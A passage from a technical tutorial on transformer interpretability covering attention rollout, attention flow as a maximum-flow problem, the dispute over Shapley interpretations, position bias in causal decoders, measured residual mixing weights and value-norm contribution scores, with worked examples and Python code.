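    r = torch.eye(W[0].shape[0])[i]
    for W_l in reversed(W):
        r = 0.5 * r + 0.5 * (r @ W_l)
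    return r
```

PyHealth follows the same steps as the first function. Other software uses the name for a different calculation. For example, OpenXAI Project's *AttentionRollout* by default takes the minimum over heads and discards 90% of the attention values. For the two heads above, the minimum is (0.1, 0.05, 0.05), which sums to only 0.2. These settings are worth checking before comparing published rollouts.

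Every row of the result should sum to 1, up to rounding error. If the rows sum to $2^d$, the code has added the identity matrix without halving the sum. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) defines rollout without the halving for a two-layer model, so its rows sum to 4. The ranking within a row stays the same, but the numbers grow quickly in a deep model, and with standard 16-bit floats the first entry overflows at layer 16. If rows sum to less than 1, some attention weights may be missing, as with the learned sink in gpt-oss.

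*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) notes that the causal mask in a decoder makes each attention matrix lower-triangular, with only zeros above the diagonal. A product of lower-triangular matrices is also lower-triangular, so any positive entry above the diagonal of the rollout puts weight on a later token and indicates a masking error. Another check is that each diagonal entry of the rollout should equal the product of the corresponding diagonal entries in the layers. For position 3 in the example, this is 0.625 × 0.75 = 0.469.

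None of these checks detects layers multiplied in the wrong order. In the three-token example, computing $\hat{A}_1 \hat{A}_2$ instead of $\hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1$ gives a last row of (0.333, 0.199, 0.469), which sums to 1, is consistent with the mask and has the right diagonal entry. Running the code on this example reveals the error, because the first two entries of that row should be 0.344 and 0.188.

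## Computing attention flow

Rollout treats an attention weight as the proportion of a vector that comes from one position. In the same paper, Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weight as a capacity, the most that can pass between two positions. Attention flow starts from the same matrices, averaged over heads and adjusted for the residual connection, and also gives each input token a score.

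### From attention weights to a flow network

A flow network is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges, each with a capacity. A flow assigns an amount to every edge so that no edge carries more than its capacity and every node except the source and the target passes on exactly what it receives. A maximum flow carries as much as possible from the source to the target.

For a model with $d$ layers, the network has $d+1$ rows, each with one node per position. The bottom row holds the input tokens, and the row above it holds the positions after layer 1. An edge runs from position $i$ in row $\ell$ to position $j$ in the row below, and its capacity is the entry of $\hat{A}_\ell$ in row $i$ and column $j$. To score the input tokens, the user runs a maximum-flow algorithm separately for each one, with the last position in the top row as the source and the token as the target.

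In the three-token example used for rollout, the last position's edges in layer 2 have capacities 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625. A path can carry no more than its smallest capacity. With only two layers, no two paths to the same token share an edge, so the path minima simply add up:

- Token 1: min(0.25, 1) + min(0.125, 0.25) + min(0.625, 0.1) = 0.475
- Token 2: min(0.125, 0.75) + min(0.625, 0.15) = 0.275
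- Token 3: min(0.625, 0.75) = 0.625

The total is 1.375, more than the last position can send out, because each token's flow is calculated separately with the network's full capacity available. Dividing each flow by the total gives 0.345, 0.200 and 0.455, close to the rollout scores of 0.344, 0.188 and 0.469.

From three layers upwards, paths can share edges, and adding their minima would count the shared capacity twice. Suppose the top edge has capacity 0.3 and leads to a node with two onward routes to token 1, each with capacity 0.4. Both paths have a minimum of 0.3, but the flow is 0.3, not 0.6. This is why the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm, such as the one in the Python library NetworkX:

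```python
import networkx as nx

def flow_row(A, i):
    G = nx.DiGraph()
    for l, A_l in enumerate(A, start=1):
        for j in range(A_l.shape[0]):
            for k in range(j + 1):
                if A_l[j, k] > 0:
                    G.add_edge((l, j), (l - 1, k), capacity=float(A_l[j, k]))
    top = (len(A), i)
    return [nx.maximum_flow_value(G, top, (0, k)) for k in range(i + 1)]
```

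Here `A` is the list of residual-adjusted matrices, starting with the first layer. On the example, `flow_row(A, 2)` should return 0.475, 0.275 and 0.625.

### Minimum edges and products

Attention flow and rollout differ most in deep models, because length alone doesn't weaken a path in attention flow. For a path with 32 edges of weight 0.5, attention flow uses the minimum weight, 0.5, while rollout uses the product, about 0.0000000002.

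Attention flow also makes the scores more even. Suppose the last position gives position $m$ an attention weight of $w$ in every layer. Flow can cross from the last position to $m$ in any of the $d$ layers, over an edge of capacity $w/2$, and then stay at $m$ down to the token. The residual connection gives each edge between the same position in adjacent layers a capacity of at least 0.5, so together these paths carry at least $\min(dw/2, 0.5)$. In a 32-layer model, a weight of 1/32 in every layer is enough for a flow of 0.5. No token's flow can exceed 1, because the last position's outgoing capacities sum to 1, so a token with ten times that weight can score at most twice as high.

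Abnar and Zuidema saw this flattening in their own heat maps, where flow gave similar scores to a set of attended tokens. They considered it an advantage, arguing that both methods rest on rough assumptions, so rollout's stricter accounting does not necessarily make it more accurate.

A capacity is only an upper limit, so a high flow shows that the attention edges had room for the information, but not that the information arrived or that the model used it. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021) computed flow from the decoders of translation models back to the source words, to see whether models that dropped a negation had failed to pass it on. The study found no deficiency that would help detect or fix the errors.

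### The 2020 comparison

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on their small encoder for subject-verb agreement. The classifier reads the final vector of an extra token, CLS, so they scored the input tokens from that position. On 2,000 test sentences, they measured each score's rank correlation with the effect of blanking out tokens and with gradients. These are the averages for the final layer:

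| Token score | Correlation with blank-out | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The standard deviations across sentences run from 0.22 to 0.39. Flow reached 0.70 with blank-out by layer 3, where rollout was still at 0.51.

Final-layer attention is a weak baseline here. Raw attention in the first layer correlated at 0.69 with blank-out and 0.53 with gradients, so a user of this model could have read the first layer instead of computing rollout. Only flow's 0.61 correlation with gradients is clearly better.

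The result also didn't carry over to a second model, DistilBERT, a compressed version of the BERT encoder. On 100 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentiment, the final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, too low for any of the three to be a usable substitute for gradients in that model.

A later test on BERT classifiers gives flow somewhat more support. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, masked the top-ranked 10% to 90% of tokens and averaged the drop in the predicted label's probability. Plain flow caused a larger drop than rollout on four of five datasets (0.371 against 0.322 on SST-2, for example), but did worse on IMDB's long film reviews (0.313 against 0.354). Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients before computing flow gave a larger drop on all five. Unlike the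 original method, their plain flow leaves out the residual connection and computes one flow from all final positions to all tokens.

### The Shapley dispute

Part of attention flow's appeal came from a claim that its scores are Shapley values. In game theory, a Shapley value is a player's fair share of what a group achieves together. Let $v(S)$ be the payoff that a set $S$ of players can achieve. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in payoff on joining. Averaging over all $n!$ orders $R$ gives player $i$ the value

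$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_R \left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right],$$

where $P_i^R$ is the set of players who joined before $i$. The values add up to the payoff of the whole group, interchangeable players get equal shares, and a player who never changes the payoff gets zero. With a further condition on adding games together, no other division satisfies all of these.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, treat the tokens of one layer as players in a cooperative game. The payoff of a set of tokens is the total flow when only those tokens let flow pass. They compute one maximum flow on the whole network and argue that each token's outflow is its Shapley value. On their account, blocking one token removes its outflow and leaves the other tokens' outflows unchanged, because tokens in the same layer have no edges between them. Each token then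 adds the same amount to the payoff regardless of the order in which tokens join the set.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, reject that step because tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In their counterexample, two tokens each have an edge of capacity 0.5 to a shared node, which can pass on only 0.5. The payoff is therefore 0.5 for either token alone and for both together. Whichever token joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. Computing a separate maximum flow for each token gives 0.5 each, a total of twice the payoff. A single maximum flow for both can split the 0.5 in any way, even giving all of it to one token, although the tokens are interchangeable.

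Normalising the separate flows gives the Shapley values in this symmetric case but not in general. In the three-token example, recomputing the maximum flow for every subset of tokens gives Shapley values of 0.3625, 0.1375 and 0.5, whereas normalising the separate flows gives 0.345, 0.200 and 0.455.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raise a different objection: a network can have many maximum flows of the same size, so the token scores taken from one of them are not unique. In the example, the largest joint flow from position 3 to all three tokens is 1. It can deliver 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625, which puts token 3 first, or 0.475, 0.15 and 0.375, which puts token 1 first. When they built the same network in both directions, the token scores differed for every sentence they tried. Their remedy adds a penalty for pushing any edge close to zero or to its capacity:

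$$-\mu \sum_e \left[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\right],$$

where $f_e$ is the flow on edge $e$, $u_e$ is its capacity, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalised problem has exactly one solution. In the bottleneck, it has to split the flow evenly. Separate flows for each token don't need this repair, because the size of a maximum flow is unique even when its route is not.

Metzger and colleagues still call the flows from their own method Shapley values, but they describe the result as trivial. They compute a separate flow for each token and define the payoff of a set as the sum of its members' flows. A token therefore adds the same amount to any set it joins, so its flow is its Shapley value. Any list of numbers can be treated this way. If three tokens score 3, 1 and 7, those scores are the Shapley values of the game that adds them up. In the bottleneck example, this payoff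 is 1 for the two tokens together, although the network can carry only 0.5. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's proof for their penalised flow has the same form, since their payoff adds up fixed outflows. Rollout scores would also be Shapley values under an additive payoff. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that they can't be, but they consider only payoffs that add up the attention the players give.

Even the true Shapley values of the flow game would reveal little about the model's output. Computing the payoff never involves running the model with a token removed, so a score of zero guarantees only that the token adds nothing to the flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the payoff does not measure whether the prediction is correct, though they take it to reflect the model's confidence. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen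 and Strümke (2025) still cite the 2021 proof as sound, but they point out that Shapley values from an attention-based game describe the model only to the extent that the game approximates it.

Attention flow can give a low score to a token that changes the model's prediction. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier, built on the encoder RoBERTa, that assigned "John is a good killer" a 0.89 probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji cut this to 0.10 and made "positive" the top label, but attention flow still ranked "killer" first among the ordinary tokens and gave the emoji a low score. The researchers also found heads whose flow to the emoji was 1.0, but they had followed the same head number through every layer, a shortcut whose results they say need careful interpretation.

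### Flow networks for decoders

Metzger and colleagues also extended the construction to decoders. Their network has edges only where the causal mask allows attention, and it ends at the top-row position that predicts the next token. In encoder-decoder models, they connect the encoder's final row to every layer of the decoder.

Positional independence requires every token to score $c$ when every edge has the same capacity $c$. Raw flow doesn't meet this requirement because the mask gives earlier tokens more routes than later ones. With two or more layers, token $m$ can reach the predicting position $n$ through any of the $n-m+1$ positions from $m$ to $n$. Each route carries $c$, so the flow is $(n-m+1)c$. For a prediction at position 3, the three tokens get $3c$, $2c$ and $c$, so their flows must be divided by 3, 2 and 1.

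The published divisor is $1+(O-(n-m))-m$, where $O$ is the number of tokens. The two $m$ terms cancel, which leaves $O-n+1$. Every token has the same divisor for a given prediction, so the correction can't change the tokens' ranking. At the last position, where $n=O$, the divisor is 1 and the correction has no effect.

They also describe the bias as favouring later tokens, because these have more incoming edges. That is true when comparing predictions, since the flow from a given token grows with $n$. But a token summary compares input tokens for one prediction, where the bias favours early tokens. This fits their results for GPT-2 and the dialogue model DialoGPT, in which the first token contributed the most flow whatever the text. In one DialoGPT example, it received more than twice the flow of any other token. Attention sinks probably explain part of this, so the bias from counting routes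 may be smaller than the heat maps suggest.

Dividing by $n-m+1$ assumes equal capacities throughout, which can't occur in a real decoder because softmax rows sum to 1. The divisor still works if attention is uniform and there is no residual connection, since the flow to token $m$ is then $(n-m+1)/n$. With the residual connection, it overcorrects. On a text of 1,000 tokens with uniform attention, the last token's flow is 0.5005 and the first token's can't exceed 1, but the correction divides the first token's score by 1,000 and leaves the last token's unchanged. A safer correction is to divide by the flows computed under uniform attention in the same network. This requires a second round of maximum-flow computations, but the results can be reused for every text of the same length.

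### Cost and shortcuts

Abnar and Zuidema give the running time of attention flow as order $d^2 \cdot n^4$ for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, compared with $d \cdot n^2$ for one row of rollout. With 32 layers and 2,048 tokens, the first bound is about 134 million times the second. Solvers usually run far faster than these worst-case bounds suggest, but the network for one text of that length still has 67 million edges, and every token needs its own maximum-flow computation.

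The published timings come from very short texts. On a ten-word sentence, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht measured 2.3 seconds for flow and 0.15 seconds for rollout. Metzger and colleagues needed 1.4 to 2.1 seconds for a seven-word prompt and up to six generated tokens on the 12-layer GPT-2. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* left flow out of its experiments because it was too slow, and those experiments used models much smaller than current decoders. In theory, there are algorithms whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of edges, but Azarkhalili and Libbrecht expect flow to remain slow on long inputs, partly because this kind of optimisation is hard to run in parallel.

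Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the network by skipping inner layers, averaging several layers into one, or merging tokens such as "predict" and "ed". Under the $d^2 \cdot n^4$ bound, merging 32 layers into 8 would cut the computation by a factor of 16, and so would merging tokens in pairs. But merging layers removes the indirect routes that flow is supposed to trace. In the three-token example, averaging the two layers leaves a single layer whose last row is 0.175, 0.1375 and 0.6875, so token 1's share falls from 0.345 to 0.175. When tokens are merged, the weights going to them should be added, not averaged, or the rows will no longer sum to 1.

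Another way to save time is to keep the network but not maximise the flow. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, do this for Qwen3 decoders to decide which tokens of a model's reasoning to reward during training. They average attention over heads and the middle third of the layers, which leaves one node per token. They rescale each token's outgoing edges so that only routes to the answer count and the edges sum to 1, then push one unit of flow from the question to the answer. Because weights multiply along each path, the calculation is closer to rollout than to maximum flow. It increased training time by 2.2% to 4.5%.

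## Correcting rollout for causal masks and residual connections

In a deep decoder, standard rollout gives nearly all its weight to the first token, regardless of the text. The causal mask lets weight move only toward earlier tokens, and with a mixing weight of 0.5, nearly all of it reaches the first token within a few dozen layers. Because the mask is part of the model, the main correction is to replace 0.5 with a value measured in the model.

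### Why the weight drifts

The coin tosses described earlier define a random walk from the last position down through the layers. At each layer, the walk stays where it is with probability 1 − λ and otherwise moves to a position sampled from the attention weights. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends there. In a decoder, the walk can't move to a later position, so it can't leave token 1 once it gets there.

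Suppose attention is uniform, so position *i* gives 1/*i* to each token it can reach. At each layer, the second token keeps 1 − λ through the residual connection and λ/2 through attention. After 32 layers, its weight on itself is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^{32},$$

which is 0.0001 at λ = 0.5 and 0.44 at λ = 0.05. Token 1 gets the rest.

The same factor applies to longer texts. A uniform attention step halves the average distance from the first token, so each layer multiplies that distance by 1 − λ/2. On a text of 1,000 tokens with λ = 0.5, 32 layers reduce the average distance from 999 positions to 0.1, so token 1 holds at least 90% of the weight. With λ = 0.05, the average distance is still 444 positions.

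Attention sinks speed up the drift. If every position gives token 1 an attention weight of 0.8, rollout at λ = 0.5 moves 40% of the remaining weight to token 1 at each layer, and after 32 layers less than a ten-millionth is left for all other tokens. Lee notes that sinks may instead slow mixing in the model itself, but rollout does not account for their short value vectors.

Abnar and Zuidema warned that both rollout and flow would favour initial tokens in a decoder. They proposed first normalising by each position's receptive field, the positions it can attend to, but gave no formula. The simplest version has no effect, because dividing each weight in row *i* by the even share 1/*i* multiplies the whole row by *i*, and rescaling the row to sum to 1 undoes this.

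Another option is to divide the finished scores by those that uniform attention would produce, as with attention flow. At λ = 0.5, however, uniform attention gives the last of 1,000 tokens a score of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 32 layers, so dividing by it greatly magnifies tiny differences in the rollout. Division would also remove any real tendency of the model to attend more to early tokens.

### Collapse as depth grows

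Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that the drift ends in complete collapse if a model consists only of attention. Their model has one head per layer and no residual connections or MLP blocks. They make two assumptions: a single constant limits the size of every query and key matrix, and the product of the value matrices stays bounded however many layers there are. The product of the attention matrices then gives token 1 a weight that approaches 1 at every position. For any later token *j*, the weight after *t* + 1 layers is at most

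$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^t,$$

where *C* and ε are constants between 0 and 1.

The assumptions keep attention scores within a fixed range, so softmax gives every permitted token a weight of at least ε. Each layer therefore moves at least a fraction ε of the remaining weight to token 1, and the mask stops it from returning. But if the scores in a row differ by up to 10 on a 1,000-token text, ε could be only 0.00000005, and the bound for token 2 would take about 15 million layers to halve. The theorem explains why weight drifts toward token 1, but the speed of the drift in a real model depends on the actual attention weights.

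Sliding windows don't prevent the collapse. Wu and colleagues show that the weight still goes to the first token of the whole text, though a narrower window slows it down. A penalty on distance also pulls against the drift. ALiBi, a positional method used in some older open models, subtracts *m* times the distance between two tokens from their attention score. In one layer this favours the nearest tokens, but the number of paths to more distant tokens grows with depth. Up to constant factors, the weight on a token *x* positions back after *t* + 1 layers is

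$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx},$$

which peaks at about *x* = *t*/(*e^m* − 1). With *m* = 0.8, the peak is 25 tokens back after 32 layers and 51 tokens back after 64.

Large trained models don't show the predicted collapse, a gap that, according to Herasimchyk and colleagues, the earlier work left as an open problem. They address it by adding the residual connection, with a mixing weight λ that can differ between layers. Their theorem keeps the bound on query and key matrices, limits how much the value matrices can enlarge vectors over all layers, and bounds any positional terms added to the scores. The outcome then depends on the sum of the mixing weights:

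- If the sum stays finite as layers are added, every position keeps some weight on its own token.
- If the sum grows without limit, all the weight goes to token 1.

Any fixed positive λ falls under the second case, so a residual connection alone doesn't prevent collapse. A λ that shrinks with depth may not prevent it either. With uniform attention and λ set to 1 divided by the layer number, the second token's weight on itself is 0.10 after 32 layers and keeps falling toward zero. If λ is 1 divided by the square of the layer number, the weight levels off at about 0.36.

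A real model has finitely many layers, so its mixing weights always have a finite sum, and we can't use the theorem to tell whether the model has "collapsed". The theorem does suggest that this sum, the total mixing, is useful to report. For 32 layers, it is 16 at λ = 0.5 but only 1.6 at λ = 0.05.

*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) studies a related limit, in which depth becomes continuous. As Herasimchyk and colleagues describe it, the total mixing τ stays fixed while the number of steps grows and each step shrinks. Under uniform attention, the second token's weight on itself then approaches $e^{-\tau/2}$. For τ = 1.6 this is 0.45, close to the 0.44 calculated above for 32 separate layers. The paper's simulations use only 48 positions and no pretrained models.

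At finite depth, adding a layer shifts the rollout's weight toward earlier tokens, while lowering λ or favouring recent tokens through positional encoding shifts it toward later ones. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove these results on the condition that, for every *k*, later positions give the first *k* tokens no more total weight than earlier positions do. Together, these effects often produce a U-shape, with high weight at both ends of the sequence. Language models also tend to retrieve information less well from the middle of a long text, a problem known as "lost in the middle".

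The U-shape isn't guaranteed. In a three-token counterexample, the last token attends almost entirely to the second, which attends almost entirely to itself. With a total mixing of 2, the second token ends up with 0.84 of the weight.

### The U-shape before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U-shape is present even in an untrained model. With random weights, queries and keys have no systematic relationship, so attention is close to uniform. If λ is also the same in every layer, rollout has an exact formula. For a long text, let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the length. After *d* layers, its weight relative to an even share is

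$$\sum_{r=1}^{d}\binom{d}{r}\lambda^r(1-\lambda)^{d-r}\,\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!},$$

and the last token receives an additional $(1-\lambda)^d$ through the residual connection alone. Each term covers the paths with *r* attention steps. A single attention step gives a flat profile, and further steps tilt it toward the start.

Chowdhury compared the theory with gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B and found a rank correlation of 0.99. The profile was almost the same with and without rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. This makes sense because rotating a random vector leaves it just as random. These results are good evidence that a U-shape doesn't need training or positional encoding.

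The paper calls the middle of the text a "factorial dead zone", which is too strong for a model with small λ. Without a residual connection, a token halfway through the text gets about 10⁻²⁶ of an even share after 24 layers. At λ = 0.05, the formula gives it 0.55 of an even share. Chowdhury notes that paths combining attention and residual steps raise the weight of the middle. The last token's extra weight falls from 0.29 at λ = 0.05 to 6 × 10⁻⁸ at λ = 0.5.

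### Measuring the mixing weight

Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate λ from the sizes of the vectors that the attention block adds together. Let $X_{\ell-1}$ be the residual stream before the attention block in layer ℓ, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ the block's output, and $X_\ell$ their sum. Then

$$\lambda_\ell=\frac{\|X_\ell\|+\|\mathrm{Attn}_\ell\|-\|X_{\ell-1}\|}{2\|X_\ell\|}.$$

This is attention's Shapley value in a game between the residual stream and the attention output, where the payoff is the length of their sum. Dividing the value by that length gives attention's share of the total.

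Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and the attention output has length 2, at right angles to it. Their sum has length √104, or about 10.2, so

$$\lambda=\frac{10.2+2-10}{2\times10.2}\approx0.11.$$

λ would be 0.17 if the two vectors pointed the same way and 0 if they pointed in opposite directions. Attention can therefore have an effect even when λ is 0, because in the second case attention would have shortened the residual stream by a fifth.

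A simpler formula divides the attention output's length by the sum of the two lengths, which gives 0.17 at any angle. The difference between 0.11 and 0.17 compounds across layers. After 80 layers of uniform attention, the second token keeps 0.012 of its own weight using 0.11, but only 0.001 using 0.17.

The published method measures lengths over all tokens at once, so a sink token with an extreme vector could distort the result. Suppose 255 tokens have residual vectors of length 10, the first token has one of length 1,000, and every attention output has length 2 at right angles. The formula then gives λ = 0.016 for the whole layer, although λ is 0.11 at every position except the first. For a summary of one prompt, it seems safer to calculate λ separately at each position:

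```python
def mixing_weight(before, attn):
    size = lambda x: torch.linalg.norm(x.float(), dim=-1)
    after = before.float() + attn.float()
    return (size(after) + size(attn) - size(before)) / (2 * size(after))

def mixed_rollout_row(W, lam, i):
    r = torch.eye(W[0].shape[0])[i]
    for W_l, lam_l in zip(reversed(W), reversed(lam)):
        r = (1 - lam_l) * r + (lam_l * r) @ W_l
    return r
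```

`before` and `attn` have one row per token. Each row of `attn` must be the vector that the model adds to the residual stream, after the output projection. `W` is the same list as in `rollout_row`, and `lam` holds the mixing weights in the same order. The conversion to 32-bit numbers matters because the formula subtracts two lengths that may be nearly equal.

A lower λ leaves more weight on a position's own token. In the earlier three-token rollout example, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.11 raises token 3's share from 0.47 to 0.87. A user comparing earlier words should therefore report the last token's weight separately.

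Chowdhury objects that measuring mixing weights in trained models can't separate the effects of architecture and training. This weakens the claim that the U-shape is architectural, but it doesn't count against using measured weights to summarise a trained model, because such a summary should include what the model has learned.

### Agreement with gradients over a corpus

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their correction on ten pretrained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. Five use ALiBi and five use RoPE, though one of the RoPE models omits it from some layers. For each model, they took 1,000 prompts of 256 tokens and measured the size of the gradient of the predicted next token's probability with respect to each input embedding. They then averaged these sizes at each position and rescaled the averages to sum to 1, which gave a profile of influence from the first position to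 the last.

They compared it with rollout profiles using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that weight would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. On three corpora, which makes 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distances were:

| Mixing weight | Average distance from gradient profile |
|---|---|
| 1 (attention only) | 0.62 |
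| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 |

In a 256-token text, 0.60 corresponds to about 153 positions and 0.09 to about 23. The measured weights gave the smallest distance in all 30 combinations.

This is strong evidence against using λ = 0.5 in these models, but the two baselines are easy to beat because both put almost everything near the first token. A distance of 0.62 from such a profile means that the gradient influence lies, on average, about 62% of the way through the text. A flat profile has its average at 50%, so its distance from the gradients would be at least 0.12. Including a flat baseline would have shown how much of the improvement came from predicting the shape rather than from avoiding this collapse towards the first token.

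The size of the improvement also depends on the model and the length of the text, as these distances on Wikipedia text show:

| Model | Layers | 256 tokens, λ = 0.5 | 256 tokens, measured λ | 2,048 tokens, λ = 0.5 | 2,048 tokens, measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7B (ALiBi) | 30 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Falcon 7B (ALiBi) | 36 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| BLOOM 176B (ALiBi) | 70 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
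| Qwen2.5 7B (RoPE) | 28 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (RoPE) | 80 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

In BLOOM 7B, measuring λ hardly helps on the longer texts, probably because ALiBi keeps each attention step short, so 30 layers don't carry the weight all the way to the beginning of the text.

The formula for λ matters too. On the FineWeb-Edu corpus, the average distance was 0.24 with the simpler ratio of lengths and 0.10 with the Shapley formula. The ratio did better on three of the five ALiBi models but much worse on every RoPE model, reaching a distance of 0.48 on Qwen2.5 72B. Although the researchers didn't fit λ to the gradients, using a reasonable alternative definition can lose much of the improvement.

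### Checks that change the model or the input

Gradients can miss the effect of removing a token, so the researchers repeated the comparison with blank-out on FineWeb-Edu. They set each token's embedding to zero in turn and recorded how much the score of the originally predicted token changed. The average distance from this profile was 0.64 for attention alone, 0.63 for λ = 0.5 and 0.10 for measured λ. The gradient and blank-out profiles differed by 0.06 on average, so the remaining error is not much larger than the difference between the two measures. The fit was worse for some models, with distances of 0.17 for BLOOM 176B and 0.20 for Qwen2.5 72B.

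In a further test, they multiplied the attention output in every layer of six of the models by 0.8 or 1.2. Before measuring the result, they used the formula for λ to predict how the influence of the first 26 and last 26 positions would change. All 24 predictions had the right sign, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

The predicted sizes were less accurate. For MPT-7B with attention scaled by 0.8, rollout predicted that the last 26 positions would gain 8.9 percentage points of influence, but they gained 1.6. One reason is that the prediction kept the original attention patterns, while the intervention also changed what later layers attended to. The 24 signs also aren't independent, because scaling attention down and up should have opposite effects, and a loss of influence at one end of the text often comes with a gain at the other. The test supports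 the claim that stronger attention moves influence toward the start, but gives little support to the predicted amounts.

Rollout still omits normalisation, which may have its own effect on position. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kim and colleagues that layer normalisation makes second-layer attention scores favour recent tokens in a simplified model, even with residual connections. The result covers only the order of scores within one layer, so it doesn't provide a correction for rollout over many layers. The close fit in the ALiBi models suggests that a position profile can be accurate without correcting for normalisation.

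### Position profiles and individual prompts

All these distances compare profiles averaged over a corpus, so they show whether rollout predicts how much influence a given position has on average, not whether it finds the relevant words in one prompt. This is especially clear in the ALiBi test, where the researchers isolated the effect of position by removing everything in the attention scores that depended on the text, leaving only the causal mask and the distance penalty. The resulting attention matrices are the same for every prompt of a given length, so "France" in "The capital of France is" would get the same score as any other word in its place.

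Removing the content from RoPE models in this way would also remove the positional information, so the researchers instead adjusted these models' attention weights for what each head writes, then averaged them over the corpus. None of the profiles in the test comes from ordinary rollout on a model's own attention patterns. The 0.60 therefore doesn't measure how badly standard rollout performs on real patterns, and the 0.09 doesn't show that replacing λ alone would fix it.

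Trained models also respond to content in ways that a smooth position profile can't capture. Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators and measured gradients in Qwen2-0.5B before and after training. The gradients formed a smooth U-shape before training, and afterwards they kept that overall shape but had sharp spikes at the document boundaries. Testing whether rollout finds such tokens requires comparing its scores with gradients or interventions on each prompt separately.

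## Weighting attention by what each head writes

Measuring λ corrects the share of each layer's step that goes to attention, but rollout still divides that share among tokens by attention weight alone, even when a heavily attended token has a very short value vector. Contribution weights replace each attention weight with a number that also depends on the token's value vector.

### The length of the written vector

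Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output at position *i* as a sum with one term per token:

$$o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the vector that the head reads at position *j*, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value matrix and the head's part of the output projection. Many current decoders omit the bias $b_V$. The score for token *j* is the length of its term, $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$.

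Suppose a head gives token 1 a weight of 0.9 and token 2 a weight of 0.1, and their vectors $f(x)$ have lengths 0.1 and 2. The weighted vectors then have lengths 0.09 and 0.2. Token 2 contributes more than twice as much as token 1 with a ninth of the attention, and its share of the sum of the two lengths is 0.69.

Token 1 in this example is a typical attention sink. In the encoder BERT-base, the separator token that ends each passage is often one too. Kobayashi and colleagues analysed 992 sequences from Wikipedia and found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's attention weight and the length of its vector, compared with −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Rare words also had longer vectors than common ones (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank) but received nearly the same attention weights.

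A token's score for a whole layer should be the length of the sum of its terms from all heads. If two heads write (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from the same token, their terms cancel, but adding their lengths would give 2.

Researchers also score heads by the length of their output vectors. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages this length over a text, and measures each head's causal effect separately by ablation. It computes the length before the output projection, so the score doesn't reflect any stretching or shrinking by $W_O$.

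### Adding the residual connection and normalisation

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the sum to the whole attention block. The residual connection adds $x_i$ to position *i*'s own term. Normalisation looks harder to split, because it divides by a quantity that depends on the entire sum. But the same divisor applies to every term, so the split is exact. For a sum $y=\sum_j y_j$,

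$$\mathrm{LN}(y)=\sum_j g_y(y_j)+\beta, \qquad g_y(y_j)=\frac{y_j-m(y_j)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma,$$

where *m* is the mean of a vector's entries, *s* is their standard deviation, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

BERT normalises after adding the residual connection. Most current decoders normalise the block's input instead, so the normalisation is part of *f* and the block's output is added to the residual stream unscaled.

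By including the full block, the researchers could measure how much of each position's output came from other tokens. This share averaged 18.8% in BERT-base, whereas rollout's equal weighting of attention and the residual connection implies 48.6%. The share also ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, so a single mixing weight for the whole model would fit many positions badly.

### ALTI: distance from the output

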